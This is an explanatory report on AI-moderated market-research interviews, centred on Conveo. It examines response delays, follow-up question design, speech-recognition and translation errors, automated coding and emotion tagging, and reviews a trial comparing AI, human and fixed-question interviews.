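| Step | Delay in milliseconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the end of the answer | 543 | LiveKit |
| Starting the reply, detecting a sentence and synthesising speech | 755 | AI Engineer |
| Recognising speech, network and playback | 200 | Assumption |
| Total | 1,498 | |

The total is about 1.5 seconds, or more than seven times the usual human gap. The figures come from different systems, so they don't measure any one product. A platform that waits for the language model to finish its response before speaking would take longer.

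Over 30 turns, the delays add up to only 45 seconds. The bigger risk is that a participant takes the silence for a broken connection, or starts talking again just as the moderator begins. *Voice-to-Voice Improvements*, an update from Outset, one of Conveo's rivals, lists slow responses among the common reasons participants lose patience or drop out. A short wait can also help, since many human interviewers stay silent on purpose to get people to say a little more.

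With a send button, the software doesn't need to detect the end of an answer, which would cut the estimated delay to just under a second. Conveo's *We write about the parts that were hard* describes the company's voice system as "measured in milliseconds". The engineers promise numbers from production, but this introduction to their site gives none. A buyer can measure the delay by timing 20 replies in a test interview on an ordinary phone connection.

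### Models that work directly with speech

A single model can also take in speech and produce speech without converting it to text in between. *What I’ve Learned Building Voice Applications*, a letter to developers, contrasts this design with the chain of separate models. The single model receives the speaker's tone, pitch and pauses along with the words, and it can respond faster because no model has to wait for another. A related letter, *Wait Your Turn! Conversation by Voice Versus Text*, discusses using a single model to handle the interruptions and overlaps of spoken conversation, which systems based on strict turns handle poorly.

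The chain has a large advantage for research because it leaves a transcript of exactly what the language model received. A researcher who finds a strange probe can then check whether speech recognition or the language model caused it. With a direct model, the platform has to make a separate transcript, which may not match what the model responded to. A chain can also ask a question word for word more easily, because the software can send the researcher's text straight to the synthesiser.

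A direct model may also misinterpret tone. A flat "it was fine" could mean disappointment, tiredness or nothing, and a wrong interpretation may lead the moderator to ask about a disappointment the participant never felt. Outset calls its interviews "voice-to-voice", but either design could fit that label, so a buyer has to ask what the language model receives.

### How the software chooses a probe

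On the platform that Deng and colleagues used, GPT-5.1 decided what to do next and wrote the question in the same step. Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues (2026), in *AInterviewer*, split this work into smaller decisions. Their open-source system, which conducts typed interviews, uses language models to answer three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the participant already answered the next main question?
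- Is the participant refusing to answer?
- Has the interviewer asked enough follow-ups?

If the participant has already covered a main question, another model can reword it to build on what they said. A separate model writes the follow-up questions.

In the detergent interview, the woman has now explained what she compared the price with, and she isn't refusing to answer. The guide also covers how she used the pouch, and she has mentioned spills without describing one, so the system should probe again. If it moved on instead, the researcher could look up which of the three decisions was wrong, which wouldn't be possible if the system made them all in a single step.

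A language model can ask the same question twice in different words, so the software needs a separate check for repetition. *Modular AI-Powered Interviewer with Dynamic Question Generation and Expertise Profiling* (Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares each new question with the earlier ones by meaning and rejects duplicates. The system also writes a reason of up to 25 words for each follow-up. These reasons would help a researcher review interviews, although they may not be what actually produced the questions. A strict ban on repetition also has a drawback, because good interviewers sometimes return to a question on purpose to get a fuller answer.

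The researcher's settings can also cause repetition. Conveo's deepest setting requires the moderator to ask at least two follow-ups, even if the first answer is complete. The automatic setting has no minimum and is safer for simple questions.

### What makes a good follow-up

Gårdhus and colleagues write that a probe should help participants develop their own answers and should always be relevant to what they originally said. A leading probe instead supplies part of the answer. The differences in wording can be small, as these possible responses to the woman's remark about spilling show:

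| Probe | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "You said you spill a lot. What happened the last time you poured from a pouch?" | Good. It uses her words and asks about one occasion. |
| "How frustrating is the spilling?" | Leading. She has not said that it frustrates her. |
| "Would a better spout bring you back?" | Leading. It supplies the remedy and asks her to predict her own behaviour. |
| "How do you pour it, and what do you use now?" | Confusing. She will probably answer only half of it. |
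| "Can you tell me more?" | Neutral but vague. She may go back to talking about the price. |

Ivey and colleagues tested which kinds of interview answers are useful. They collected 343 interview transcripts from 14 academic projects and the resulting papers. GPT-5.4 rated how much each of 16,940 responses contributed to the published findings. The team also measured ten qualities that textbooks or developers of AI interviewers recommend, such as clarity, length and specific detail. On a sample of 100 excerpts, the model agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

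A response's relevance to the study's research questions predicted its contribution far better than any other quality. Relevance had a standardised coefficient of 0.54, a measure that allows comparison between qualities scored on different scales. The next best predictor was whether the person explained why a belief or experience mattered to them, with a coefficient of 0.14. Specific detail had a coefficient of only 0.06, and clarity had no detectable effect.

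Relevance to the question just asked also mattered little, with a coefficient of 0.04. A moderator should therefore be slow to steer people back when they wander. The woman's most useful remark, about the spill, came when she wandered from a question about price comparisons. It also makes little sense to use one of two probes to clarify a muddled sentence whose meaning is already plain. It would probably be better to ask how the spills affected the way she does her laundry.

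The link with relevance is partly to be expected, because a paper's findings usually answer its research questions. The measure may also undervalue surprises that the researchers had no question for, which are what Van Hove hopes to find. None of the 14 projects studied consumer products, and the analysis doesn't show which probes produced the useful answers. Still, the results suggest that developers who judge an AI moderator by how clear the answers are may be measuring the wrong thing.

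### What the AI moderator can see and hear

The platform in the windows study could record video, but the language model, GPT-5.1, received only words. If a participant had grimaced and said "it was fine", the model would have received the words without the grimace. It also would not have received long pauses or any "um" that the speech recognition model left out.

Van Hove told McGregor that Conveo's AI can analyse video for body language and tone of voice and react in real time. Conveo's marketing page *AI Probing* describes software that detects when participants hesitate, contradict themselves or give a superficial answer, and then follows up. Another page, *Voice AI Interview*, mentions follow-ups on "unexpectedly strong reactions". However, a language model can find contradictions and superficial answers from the transcript alone, and even some hesitation, if the person says "I don't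 know, I suppose so".

Conveo's manual describes three ways in which the software uses pictures during an interview, all of them narrower than reading body language:

- At the start, it can check whether the face is visible and the lighting is good enough, and the moderator may ask the participant to adjust the camera.
- During an answer, Conveo can compare video frames with a description such as "show their coffee machine". The manual advises against checks that need small print or a judgement of whether a brand is genuine.
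- During a task, the software can log events that the researcher defined beforehand, on camera or on a shared screen. The moderator asks about them only once the task is over, so as not to influence what the person does, according to Conveo's *Event Detection*.

Listen Labs says its own interviewer monitors the shared screen and responds to it in real time. This could help a participant who has opened the wrong page, but it could also change the behaviour the researcher wants to observe.

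Conveo analyses tone and facial expression, but presents this as a way to study recordings. In *See emotions and spot brands across your video interviews*, Vankrunkelsven announced a feature that tags six emotions and links each tag to a moment in the recording. He lists it under analysis, which happens after the interview, when the moderator can no longer ask about a participant's expression or tone.

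Van Hove is right that Conveo can analyse video during an interview and act on some of it, but its public documentation doesn't show that a participant's tone or body language changes the next question. The product may do more than the documentation describes, since Conveo says some accounts have extra preview controls and mentions experimental camera capture. Researchers can also make the camera optional, and the software has no video of participants who leave it off.

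A buyer could test whether the moderator uses tone and facial expression by having an actor give the same scripted answers in 20 interviews, ten cheerfully and ten with a grimace and a flat voice. The transcripts would have to match word for word, including every "um". If the follow-up questions differed consistently between the two groups, the moderator would be using more than words. One pair of interviews would prove little, because the questions may vary a bit anyway.

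### How interviews go wrong

Some faults are obvious from the transcript, while others are visible only in the recording.

| Fault | What the transcript shows | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Two questions with the same meaning, and perhaps a participant saying "as I said" | Compare the questions within each interview |
| Invented context | A probe that refers to something the participant never said | Look for the source of every "you mentioned" |
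| Interruption | An answer that stops mid-sentence, followed at once by a question | Listen to the end of the answer |
| Missed hesitation | An ordinary answer, followed by a new topic | Watch the recording |
| Lost connection | An answer that stops mid-sentence, followed by a long gap or nothing | Check the times and the interview's status |

Invented context is the most harmful of these because it can contaminate later answers. Deng and colleagues warn that a language model may bring fabricated content into an interview. If the moderator wrongly says "you mentioned the pouch leaks", a polite participant may go along with it, and the analyst then sees what looks like a customer complaint about leaks. The mistake can also begin earlier, because speech recognition models sometimes transcribe silence or background noise as words nobody spoke.

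A missed hesitation is the hardest fault to find, because "Yes, I'd probably buy it again" reads the same in a transcript whether the person answered at once or after four seconds. Reviewers also need the moderator's side of the recording to judge whether a pause came before or after the question ended. Conveo can include the moderator's voice in some web recordings, but the feature is still in beta, so it is worth testing before the study begins.

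Conveo tries to keep an answer going during a brief loss of connection. If the connection fails completely, the interview pauses, and the participant can usually resume by reopening the same link. The manual warns participants not to assume the software captured the interrupted answer. If the woman's connection failed after "the bottle", she might think she had already explained the spill and not mention it again.

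Reviewers should watch some complete interviews and not rely on transcripts or selected clips. If a fault affects one interview in ten, a reviewer must watch 29 randomly chosen recordings to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At half an hour each, that takes about two days. It makes sense to start with the first batch, while the researcher can still correct the interview guide.

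## From recordings in many languages to findings

After the interviews, the client has hours of recordings and wants a few pages of findings. Software transcribes the speech, translates it, labels passages by theme, counts the labels and picks out clips. Each step uses the output of the one before, so an early mistake can end up in the report. The client's team is least likely to notice it when none of them speaks the participant's language.

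### How many languages Conveo covers

A news summary credited to Axios puts the number of languages Conveo supports at 15. Kavanagh, in *Run interviews in 48 languages and read every answer in yours*, counts 48, while Hendrickx (2026), in *Transcription in Qualitative Research*, and Achrekar both put the number above 50. The best of these figures is 48, because Kavanagh is describing a list that researchers choose from in the product, and customers can count the entries. The higher figure comes from marketing guides and may include languages that Conveo can transcribe or translate but not interview in. The figure of 15 may be out of date.

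A single count of languages also doesn't show what the software can do in each one. It may be able to interview people in a language but have no voice to read the questions aloud, or be unable to write up the results in that language. According to Kavanagh, Conveo can report in fewer languages than it can interview in, and its settings show a warning when the researcher chooses a language that has no voice. She doesn't say how many languages either limit affects.

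Conveo's rivals count supported languages differently. Listen Labs' *Multilingual Voice Interviewer* lists more than 40 languages for spoken questions and more than 90 for translated text. Askable's *How to setup AI moderated interviews in multiple languages* lists 23 and excludes Cantonese because Askable has no Cantonese voice. Conveo lets participants read the questions when there is no voice, so it could count a language that Askable would leave out. A buyer should ask each vendor about the countries in the study rather than rely on these totals.

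### What the company says about translation

Van Hove told McGregor that European companies use Conveo for research in Japan and that "there are no translation issues", since the same AI analyses every market. He is right that using one system removes some differences in method between countries. A brand that hires a separate interviewer and translator in each market can't easily tell whether Japanese customers are more reserved or the Japanese interviewer asked fewer follow-ups.

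His colleagues are more careful. Kavanagh tells clients that the translations are automatic and that they should review the translated questions and answer options and run a test interview in each language before launch. Hendrickx warns that transcription and translation "introduce failure points that compound at every stage". When the process fails, he writes, brand names come out inconsistently, regional dialects lose their distinctions and technical terms lose their meaning. He presents Conveo as the remedy but offers no error rates. Buyers would do better to follow the company's advice than to rely on the co-founder's remark.

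### How often speech recognition gets words wrong

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate. It is the number of words that the software replaced, left out or added, divided by the number of words in an exact transcript written by a person. If a customer says "the pouch costs less but I spill it" and the software writes "the couch costs less but I spill", it has replaced one word and left out another, so the rate is two errors in eight words, or 25%. For Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, researchers usually count characters instead.

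In *GigaSpeechBench*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured these rates for leading systems on spontaneous speech from YouTube and on FLEURS, an older test in which people read sentences aloud. The table shows the lowest rate any system achieved and the rate for GPT-4o Transcribe, the OpenAI model on the platform Deng and colleagues used for their English interviews. Japanese and Korean rates are based on characters.

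| Language | Reading aloud, best system | Spontaneous speech, best system | Spontaneous speech, GPT-4o Transcribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 2.7% | 9.6% | 29.2% |
| Korean | 3.8% | 9.9% | 41.3% |
| Indonesian | 2.9% | 14.9% | 38.0% |
| Filipino | 6.6% | 23.7% | 38.6% |
| Malay | 3.9% | 25.2% | 52.3% |
| Japanese | 2.4% | 25.4% | 44.3% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 7.8% | 37.1% | 64.2% |

A vendor could truthfully quote the figures in the first column and deliver transcripts whose results are much closer to those in the other two. But the YouTube figures probably overstate the errors in a research interview. Many of the clips contain background noise or people talking over each other, and Tu and colleagues deliberately looked for difficult Japanese and Korean speech. Someone answering questions alone in a quiet room is easier to transcribe.

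Scoring rules also affect comparisons between languages. *OpenWER* (Kuhn and Zimmermann, 2026) analysed 52 languages and found that better handling of spelling conventions and compound words lowered measured error rates by up to 25 percentage points. Part of the difference in error rates between two languages may therefore come from the scoring rather than from misheard words.

In *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) tested English speech recognition on recordings that are closer to a consumer interview. They had 156 people with 14 accents improvise customer service calls, mostly on laptops and phones at home, and transcribed the calls with 12 models that anyone can download. The average error rate was 7.1% for General American speakers, 10.1% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, 13.9% for Indian speakers and 14.8% for Singaporeans. Even the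 most accurate model overall had an error rate of 11.1% for Scottish speakers, compared with 5.0% for General American speakers. *Connecting the Dots*, which compares speech recognition models in order of release, describes the gap between standard and minority varieties of English as enduring.

How a product splits up the recording can matter even more than the model. Using Whisper Large v3, another OpenAI model, Beck and colleagues measured an error rate of 10.7% when people had marked the start and end of each segment, and 42.9% when software cut the audio every 30 seconds. Knowing which model a vendor uses therefore isn't enough to predict the quality of its transcripts.

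Public rankings of speech recognition models are little help for most of Conveo's languages. As of March 2026, *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) compared 86 models, but its multilingual tests covered only German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. Vendors' own figures are usually vague. For example, the research platform Discuss.io says in *Human Transcription* that its machine transcripts are generally 85–90% accurate, depending on the language and the audio.

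If a participant speaks 950 words in an interview, which takes about eight minutes, a 5% error rate means about 48 errors and a 15% rate means about 143. Most of these do no harm, but the rate counts "a" in place of "the" the same as a missing "not". A buyer who wants to know whether the transcripts are good enough therefore has to check which words are wrong or missing.

### From one missing word to a finding

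Suppose the detergent maker also sells its refill pouches in Spain. A customer there says "el detergente se me derrama", meaning that she spills the detergent. The speech recognition model misses the word "me" and writes "el detergente se derrama", the detergent spills out. The translation is "the detergent leaks", and the coding software files her answer under "leaking packs". If this happens with several customers, the report will list leaking pouches as a problem in Spain. The company will then test the seals, find nothing wrong with them and leave the spout as it is.

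One missing word adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to the error rate of a 950-word interview, and it is hard to find afterwards. Kavanagh explains that Conveo keeps the original recording and transcript beside the translation. But the Spanish sentence still reads correctly without the word, so a reviewer would have to listen to the recording to notice the mistake.

Cleaning up a transcript can also remove meaning. Hendrickx says that most corporate research uses transcripts without filler words, false starts and repeated phrases. A cleaned-up transcript might leave out either half of the answer in which the woman first said she was comparing the pouch with the bottle and then corrected herself. He recommends keeping every word when hesitation or self-correction matters.

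Unequal error rates can also create false differences between countries. Suppose half the customers in each of two countries mention spills, and the software records the remark correctly 95% of the time in one country and 80% in the other. The report will show about 48% in the first country and 40% in the second. More interviews wouldn't remove this error, just as they wouldn't fix an unrepresentative panel.

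### A comparison of AI and human moderators across cultures

A correct translation doesn't help if the moderator misjudges how people talk. Autumn McDonald and colleagues at the consultancy ADM Insights and Strategy examined this problem in an article for Quirk's. They used 34 online interviews, in English or Spanish, with Black and Latino adults in the United States about trust in brands. Five trained social scientists moderated some of the interviews, and AI moderators from two unnamed companies did the rest. All the moderators used the same guide and had 20 minutes per interview.

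The AI moderators asked questions more consistently but got shallower answers. They often mistook a pause for the end of an answer and moved on, or replied with a stock phrase such as "I understand". When participants asked to hear a question again, the software sometimes ignored them. Some participants rolled their eyes, turned away or did other things during the interview. When people spoke about racism or family stress, the AI moderators accepted the account without acknowledging how serious it was.

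The analyst who coded the transcripts didn't know that the study was a comparison or who had moderated, which makes the findings on depth more credible. But anyone judging eye rolls on video could presumably tell which participants were talking to software. The consultancy also sells the kind of research that did better, and its moderators were probably more skilled than average.

The study doesn't show that the problem is cultural, because it had no white or Asian American participants for comparison, and software that interrupts people when they pause will annoy almost anyone. McDonald and colleagues also say they could not assess whether having a moderator who resembled the participant helped. Conveo's send button should prevent many of the interruptions, but not the stock replies.

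The authors still see uses for AI moderation with these groups, such as replacing open-ended survey questions or exploring a new topic quickly. That seems right for the detergent study, but a bank that wants to know why Black customers distrust it should hire a human interviewer.

### Coding the answers

Analysis starts with coding, which means labelling passages by theme. Conveo puts its labels in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each thing the researcher wants to compare. In the pouch study, one column might be "main frustration", with values such as "price", "spills" and "storage". Researchers can base a column on the answers to one question or on the whole interview, and Conveo's software fills it in.

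Some columns contain direct counts of answers that participants chose from a list. Others contain the software's interpretation of what participants said. Conveo labels question charts based on these interpretations "Classified by AI" and warns that AI-coded categories and summaries can be wrong. Its manual gives no figure for how often they agree with a human coder.

Ivey and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 agreed closely with human raters on how useful an answer was. This is encouraging but only partly relevant to consumer studies, where the model has to decide what an answer is about.

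A buyer can measure agreement on its own study, but the raw percentage is misleading for uncommon themes. Suppose a person and the software each read the same 100 answers and each label ten of them "spills". Even if they both chose the label for only five answers, they would agree on 90 of the 100, because neither used it for 85 of them.

Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for agreement by chance. Two coders who each gave the label to ten answers at random would agree 82% of the time, because they would both leave most answers unlabelled. Kappa divides the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement:

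κ = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the human coder is right, the software in this example reports the correct total of ten customers who spill, but five of them are the wrong people. The company wouldn't notice the error until it tried to find out whether older customers spill more.

### Merging and counting

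Different labels often describe the same thing. Conveo's software merges them automatically around the middle of fieldwork and again at the end. It combines duplicate columns and nearly identical values, and it may hide columns it classifies as redundant. This saves work with labels like "too pricey" and "expensive", but the software could also wrongly merge "leaks" and "spills", similar labels that call for different repairs.

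Conveo's automatic review doesn't change values that a researcher has edited by hand, so researchers should themselves set the distinctions that matter to the decision. They also need to be careful with the button that regenerates a list of values, because it deletes existing labels, including those that people assigned by hand.

Conveo counts the themes and reports them as percentages, which it considers one of its main advances. Niels Schillewaert, its head of research, said in Research Live's *Conveo launches continuous AI research programme* that the company can now "quantify the why" and report that "67% feel this way". Whether such a figure is meaningful depends on what it is a percentage of.

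For columns that come from a single question, Conveo divides by the number of interviews in which it detected a value. Suppose 100 people complete the pouch study, the software finds a frustration in 60 of the interviews, and 40 of those concern spills. The chart will show 67%, although only 40% of all participants mentioned spills. Both percentages are correct, but a manager who sees "67%" on a slide will probably assume it refers to everyone. Conveo displays the base and the missing data beside its charts, and these should go on the slide too.

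Follow-up questions raise another problem because they differ between participants. One participant may mention spilling only because the moderator asked how she pours, while another who spills just as often may not mention it because his follow-ups were about price. Conveo rightly warns against treating a blank as a "no". The count shows only how many people mentioned spills in these interviews, so estimating how many people spill still takes a survey.

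### Choosing quotes and writing the report

Clients remember a good clip better than a percentage, so the choice of clips matters. According to Conveo's *Quote reels*, a researcher describes a theme or reaction, and the software proposes clips that the researcher can reorder and trim. Conveo advises checking the captions and leaving enough context to preserve the participant's meaning.

Clips chosen to show frustrated customers can make a problem look more common than it is. The most dramatic clip may describe something that happened to nobody else, yet it can take up as much space in a generated summary as a complaint shared by 30 people. Conveo cautions that quotes don't establish how common a view is. Researchers can limit the distortion by printing beside each clip how many people said the same thing, and by asking for a second reel of people who like pouring from the pouch.

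A language model may also misquote people by tidying a sentence, joining two remarks or inventing a quote. A translated quote is harder to verify because searching for it in the original transcript will find nothing. Hendrickx says that every theme in Conveo links to the words and the video behind it. These links make an invented quote much easier to catch, but someone still has to open them and decide whether the clip supports the claim.

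A buyer can do this by choosing 60 quotes at random from everything the software selected for the study, including those that didn't make it into the presentation. For each one, a reviewer plays the recording and answers four questions:

- Did this participant say these words?
- Does the translation keep the meaning?
- Does the answer still mean the same with the sentences before and after it?
- Does it belong under the theme where the software put it?

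If none of the 60 sampled quotes contains an error, the true error rate is probably below about 5%. If 5% of all quotes were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. If the reviewer finds one error, the upper limit rises to about 8%. At three minutes a quote, the check takes three hours.

A study in several languages needs a separate sample of quotes for each language, checked by a reviewer who speaks it. If only 20 of the 60 quotes are in Japanese and all 20 are correct, the error rate in Japanese could still be as high as 14%.

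Checking the quotes in a report can't reveal remarks the software missed, because those remarks aren't quoted. To find them, someone should read ten complete interviews before seeing the coding, write down the main points and then look for them in the report. The same person can check whether the report includes evidence against its conclusions. Conveo recommends looking for counterexamples, but a client who already has a favourite packaging design is unlikely to ask for them.

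### Reading emotions from faces and voices

Conveo's emotion tags cover happiness, surprise, sadness, anger, fear and disgust. The software infers them from a participant's face, voice and words, and charts them for each question. Vankrunkelsven gives the example of a woman who says a protein bar tastes fine while her face at the first bite suggests otherwise. If the software could find such moments reliably, it would solve a problem for food companies, because polite participants hide the reactions these companies most need to know about.

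The psychologist Paul Ekman argued that the six emotions have the same facial expressions in every culture, but other psychologists have disputed this for decades. People smile when they are embarrassed and scowl when they concentrate, and they often feel something without showing it. Software that recognises scowls well may therefore still be poor at recognising anger.

Conveo's *Emotional analysis* acknowledges that its emotion readings don't establish what a participant feels or prove that a product caused the reaction, and that combining face, voice and words doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. The intensity shown for an emotion is not the probability that the reading is right. Kavanagh adds in *Analyze what participants say, how they say it and what's on camera* that "a still face is no verdict". This advice is sound, but Conveo (2026) is much less cautious in its launch article for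 StoryLines, which says that its interviews capture the "emotional response to advertising" through tone, pace, hesitation and facial expression.

None of these texts gives an accuracy rate, and there is little independent evidence on this use. *Extracting Meaningful Insights from User Research Videos* (Ghatoray and Li, 2026) notes that little research exists on automatically extracting emotions from such recordings. It proposes a framework that, like Conveo's product, combines face, speech and text.

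Even a fairly accurate detector would make many mistakes with rare emotions. Suppose participants feel disgust during 50 of 1,000 answers. A detector that catches 80% of these and wrongly tags 10% of the others will produce 40 correct tags and 95 false ones, so about 30% of the answers it labels as disgust would be right. These rates are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any emotion that people seldom feel during customer interviews.

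The software may also detect a real emotion and attach it to the wrong cause. The participants in McDonald's study who rolled their eyes were annoyed with the AI moderator, but a chart of emotions by question could easily make that look like anger at the brand they were discussing. Missing data also causes errors, because participants who leave their cameras off give no facial data and may differ from those who turn them on.

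The tags are still useful for deciding which recordings to watch first. Researchers should not put the percentages in a report unless people have checked a random sample of the clips, preferably mixed with untagged ones so that the reviewers don't know what the software found. Emotion recognition also has legal consequences, particularly in Europe, so it is better left off when the study doesn't need it.

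### StoryLines and studies that never end

Most studies have a fixed group of participants and one report. Conveo describes StoryLines as a programme that keeps recruiting people and analyses the new interviews every week, fortnight, month or quarter. The software compares each period's findings with earlier ones and labels them, for example as "emerging", "escalating" or "ongoing".

In Conveo's funding announcement, Kees Kruythoff, a former president of Unilever North America, describes the ideal as a "digital consumer twin", although in research a digital twin usually means a model of one person. Conveo promises in its launch article that companies will spot new demand early and stop paying to repeat studies they have already done. It cites the success of Stanley's flasks and Oatly's milk as examples of noticing a change early enough, but doesn't claim that either company used StoryLines.

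The largest programme it describes included more than 12,000 interviews in seven countries over four months for an unnamed technology company. Research Live reports 2,000 interviews a month in seven markets for what is probably the same client. That rate would produce 8,000 in four months, so either the pace increased or the two sources count differently. Even 2,000 a month is far more than human interviewers could do at a reasonable price.

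If 2,000 interviews are divided equally among the countries, each has about 286. With a random sample of that size, a result of 67% would have a margin of error of about 5 points, and a country's result would have to change by about 8 points from one month to the next for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A monthly programme can therefore detect large shifts within a country, but not the faint early signals that Conveo advertises unless they persist for several months.

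Watching many themes at once also produces false alarms. If the software follows 20 themes in seven countries, it makes 140 comparisons every month. At the usual 5% threshold, about seven would look like real changes even if nothing had changed. The client should wait for a second month of data, or run a separate study, before acting on an "emerging" finding.

A change in recruitment can look like a change in customers. Suppose 10% of participants from the detergent maker's customer list complain about spills, and 20% of those from a panel do. If the share of participants from the panel rises from 20% in June to 80% in July, complaints will rise from 12% to 18%. The finding might well be labelled "escalating", although the complaint rate within each group hasn't changed. Conveo says the software may warn about changes in the sample, and a client can prevent most of them by setting the same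 quotas for each source every month.

The measurements can also change. Conveo notes that just renaming a theme can alter which findings match it. Results for a closed period can still change too, according to Conveo, because late interviews can be added and the company can rerun old analyses. It says reports that clients have already downloaded may not reflect those changes. A client should save the data behind any figure it uses for an important decision.

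Conveo calls ongoing findings "stable, dependable truths" in its introduction to StoryLines, but says on its insights page that the label "ongoing" does not establish a universal truth. The second description is correct, because a mistake in coding or translation that recurs every month will also look stable.

Keeping the same models is harder over a year than within a single study, and a new model may label the same answer differently. The client can check for this by keeping a fixed set of 50 old interviews, including some in each language, and having Conveo reprocess the recordings whenever a model changes. If "spills" rises from 12% to 18% in those 50 interviews, the change came from the software.

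## A trial against professional interviewers and fixed questions

In their interviews about windows and doors, Deng and colleagues tested an AI moderator against professional interviewers and against interviews with fixed questions. For the same number of interviews, the AI moderator found about as many customer needs as the professionals, at roughly a fifth of the cost. A customer need is a benefit the customer wants, stated separately from any product feature that might provide it. The interviews were much less useful for building models of individual customers to predict their reactions to advertising.

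### Three groups and one budget

A large North American maker of building products supplied the topic and the advertisements, an AI start-up supplied the platform, and the consultancy GBK Collective supplied the human moderators. All participants came from the Prolific panel. They spoke English, helped make home-improvement decisions, had household incomes of at least $75,000 and owned homes worth at least $250,000.

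The researchers randomly assigned people to an AI-moderated interview (139 usable records) or a static one (154). Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the two groups, so a large gap in their results almost certainly comes from the interviews.

The 24 people in the human-moderated group were not randomly assigned to it. The researchers added the group later, after feedback from peers, and recruited it separately. Recruits had to fill in a survey, book an appointment and turn up for it, and an unexpectedly large number did not turn up. Those who did may have been keener to talk than the average participant, which would make the human moderators look better than they were.

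The trial matched the groups on cost, at about $5,000 each, rather than on size. An AI-moderated or static interview cost $33.33, including $20 for the platform, and a human-moderated interview cost $163.33. No-shows reduced the number of human-moderated interviews from the planned 30 to 24, which cost $3,920 at these prices. The researchers still paid people who missed their appointments for the survey, which used some of the remaining money, so the budgets were only roughly equal.

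GBK sells human interviewing, so it had no obvious reason to want its moderators to do badly, but it also sees a future in AI moderation. Odishoo writes in *AI-Moderated Interviews*, an article for GBK, that one of the firm's partners, Jeremy Korst, has written about AI in market research with Olivier Toubia, an author of the trial.

### How much people said

People talked most to the human moderators and least in the static interviews. The figures below cover only the open-ended parts of each interview.

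| Average per participant | AI moderator | Human moderator | Static interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking time | 8.1 minutes | 11.3 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
| Words | 952 | 1,404 | 609 |
| Turns | 30.5 | 32.4 | 8.3 |

The follow-up questions did not seem to annoy participants. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their enjoyment at 5.65 with the AI moderator and 5.59 in the static interview. The researchers did not ask the human-moderated group.

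Deng and colleagues divided each topic in the interview guide into themes to measure what people covered. The purchase journey, for example, had nine. The language model GPT-4o coded every interview five times, and a theme counted as present if at least three codings included it. The model also scored the depth of each theme from 1, for a bare mention, to 4, for an answer with several specifics and clear reasons. The table gives the average number of themes covered, with the average depth in brackets.

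| Topic | Possible themes | AI moderator | Human moderator | Static interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past experience and feelings | 3 | 2.94 (2.51) | 2.92 (2.96) | 2.94 (2.53) |
| Purchase journey | 9 | 7.29 (2.56) | 6.08 (2.46) | 5.90 (2.31) |
| Brand awareness | 4 | 3.32 (2.25) | 1.79 (1.99) | 1.73 (2.14) |
| Brand perception and satisfaction | 6 | 5.88 (2.71) | 5.12 (2.38) | 5.52 (2.55) |

The human moderators got clearly deeper answers on only one topic, past experience and feelings. The guide limited the AI moderator to three turns on this topic, and participants gave it 100 words on average, compared with 412 for a human moderator. This topic accounts for more than two-thirds of the overall difference in word count. The AI moderator might have done better with more turns, but nobody tested this. The human moderators also had more time to talk, because their participants had answered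 the background questions beforehand, while the AI moderator's half hour included those questions.

The comparison is fairer for the purchase journey, where participants said 414 words on average to both kinds of moderator. Those who spoke to the AI moderator still covered about one more theme.

This scoring suits the AI moderator, though. The themes came from the objectives in the interview guide, which the AI moderator worked through until it judged them complete. If a human moderator dropped an objective to pursue something unexpected, the lost theme lowered the score and the discovery added nothing. Five runs of one model can also agree on a mistaken coding, and the researchers report no comparison with human coders.

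The scores for brand awareness need particular caution because the researchers coded only speech. One of the four themes was whether participants had heard of the partner brand, and the static interview asked this as a multiple-choice question, so a participant could answer it and get no credit. But the AI moderator's lead over the static interview doesn't rest on this topic alone. After the researchers adjusted for length, AI-moderated interviews still covered more themes in three of the four topics, so people were not just using more words to say the same things.

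### How people sounded

Software also scored how positive, energetic and assertive each participant's voice sounded, on scales from 0 to 1. Energy averaged 0.52 with a human moderator, 0.36 with the AI moderator and 0.35 in the static interview. In the same order, positivity averaged 0.53, 0.47 and 0.47, and assertiveness averaged 0.56, 0.45 and 0.45. Judging by their voices, participants were no more engaged by an AI moderator that replied to them than by a list of fixed questions.

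Some of the gap could come from differences in recording or in who keeps an appointment. But it is large, and it fits Simon Shaw's view that good human interviewers build a relationship with participants. That relationship may matter a lot in an interview about debt or illness, but in this trial the livelier conversations did not reveal more customer needs.

### Finding and counting customer needs

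Companies counted customer needs long before they had language models. *The Voice of the Customer* (Griffin and Hauser, 1991) described how product teams drew up lists of needs from interview transcripts. The lists left out solutions so that engineers wouldn't settle on one too early.

Customers rarely state a need directly. *Transforming the Voice of the Customer* (Timoshenko, Mao and Hauser, 2025) describes a customer who complained that a new toothbrush lacked the old one's 30-second timer. The analyst recorded the need as knowing how long to spend on each step of cleaning one's teeth. In the detergent study, the need behind the complaint about spilling might be "able to get the detergent into the machine without making a mess". Either a better spout or a dissolving capsule would meet that need.

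Deng and colleagues automated this work. GPT-4o read each interview once and listed the needs it found. Another model turned each need into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and software grouped needs whose numbers were close together. Each group counted as one unique need, however many people mentioned it. The 317 interviews together contained 252 unique needs.

| | AI moderator | Human moderator | Static interview |
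|---|---|---|---|
| Needs per interview | 7.5 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| Unique needs from 24 interviews | 111.5 | 109 | 75.9 |
| Interviews in the full group | 139 | 24 | 154 |
| Unique needs from the full group | 238 | 109 | 188 |

The figures for 24 AI-moderated and static interviews are averages over 2,000 random selections from the full groups. Most selections of AI-moderated interviews gave between 98 and 125 needs. The figure of 109 for human moderators comes from a single set of 24 people, and a different 24 might easily have given ten more or ten fewer. The trial therefore supports the claim that the AI moderator did about as well as the professionals, but not that it did slightly better.

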